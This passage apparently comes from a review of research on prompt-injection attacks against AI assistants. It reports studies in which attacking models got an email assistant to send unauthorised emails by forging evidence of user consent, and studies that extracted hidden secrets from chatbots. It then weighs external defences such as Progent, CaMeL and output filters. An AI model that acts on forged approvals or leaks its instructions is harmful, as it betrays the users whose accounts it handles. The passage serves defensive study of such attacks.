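Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that the difficulty goes beyond wording. In their main test, the user had asked an email assistant only for a summary, and an attacking model tried to make the assistant send an email. Ordinary emails with a claim of permission almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With up to 15 revisions in each of three parallel attempts, the attacker succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, usually by inventing evidence that the user had already agreed. The same emails worked on other companies' models in 63 to 93 percent of cases.

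An attack counted as successful if it produced any unauthorised email, even if no data was stolen. Filters struggle with these attacks because emails that falsely claim authority can look like harmless ones. Two classifiers that had to tell them apart scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

If an assistant cannot distinguish a situation where a claimed approval is genuine from one where an attacker made it up, it will act with the same probability *p* in both. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

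Meta's assistant faced almost exactly this problem, since a thief and a locked-out owner could send the same message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove every assistant will face such pairs. A program can tell the two situations apart if it can verify the sender's claim to own the account, for example by comparing an email address with the one on file. The argument is therefore strong against leaving the decision to the model, but not against automation in general.

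### Checks outside the model

Evidence for such outside checks is promising but limited. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on a chatbot with three secrets hidden in its instructions. An attacking model revised its attacks over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. Every defence that relied on a model alone leaked the secrets within 277 rounds. A simple program that blocked any answer containing part of the instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

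That perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers detected leaks by searching for exact matches, as the filter did. A secret in altered form could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. When the researchers removed the filter and combined the other defences, 5,000 attacks extracted only fragments of the instructions and no secrets. Most of the authors work at Swept AI, whose product the paper recommends.

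Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against a set of rules. It cut the success rate of attacks on a small open-weight model from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and attacks written to get around it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. The researchers describe this as one small test with a weak model and a single kind of attack. Researchers have tested most other systems of this type mainly against fixed attacks, and such tests made earlier defences look stronger than they were. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences built into the system around the model still protected against attacks that adapted.

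The tradeoff seems acceptable for many uses. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before a tool acts. Under attack, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of its tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. However, rules about actions wouldn't have stopped bunq's assistant from displaying the false message, because the assistant is supposed to display answers.

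A model that resists prompt injection may be enough protection for a bot that only explains a returns policy. If one successful injection could empty a mailbox or hand over an account, the check outside the model should be strong enough to prevent that even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

### What the record leaves out

The table can't show which company's products are safest. Microsoft, Salesforce (including Slack) and OpenAI account for 12 of the 19 cases, but researchers have good reason to test widely used products. Suppose 200 researchers examine a famous assistant and each has a 2 percent chance of finding a serious flaw. On average, four will find one. If only five researchers examine an obscure rival, each with a 10 percent chance, there is a 59 percent probability (0.9⁵) that they find nothing and the rival wrongly looks safer.

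Firms that sell security products or services carried out 15 of the 17 demonstrations. The affected vendors confirmed many of the findings, but the firms' commercial interests affect which attacks they look for and how they describe them. Announcing a zero-click theft from a well-known assistant attracts more customers than announcing a missing ownership check in an ordinary support bot, even though the second kind of fault caused the largest known harm.

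Failed attacks rarely become public, though Pluto's tests of Claude Tag are an exception. Without more such results, it is hard to tell a sound design from one that nobody has examined closely. Companies may also fix flaws they find themselves without disclosing them.

Nobody knows how many assistants have the same access as those in the table and work safely. Kaya and colleagues' survey of chatbot plugins could estimate how common some weaknesses were because it sampled websites instead of collecting successful attacks. No comparable survey seems to exist for assistants that read company mail or change customers' accounts, so the cases can illustrate how these assistants fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.
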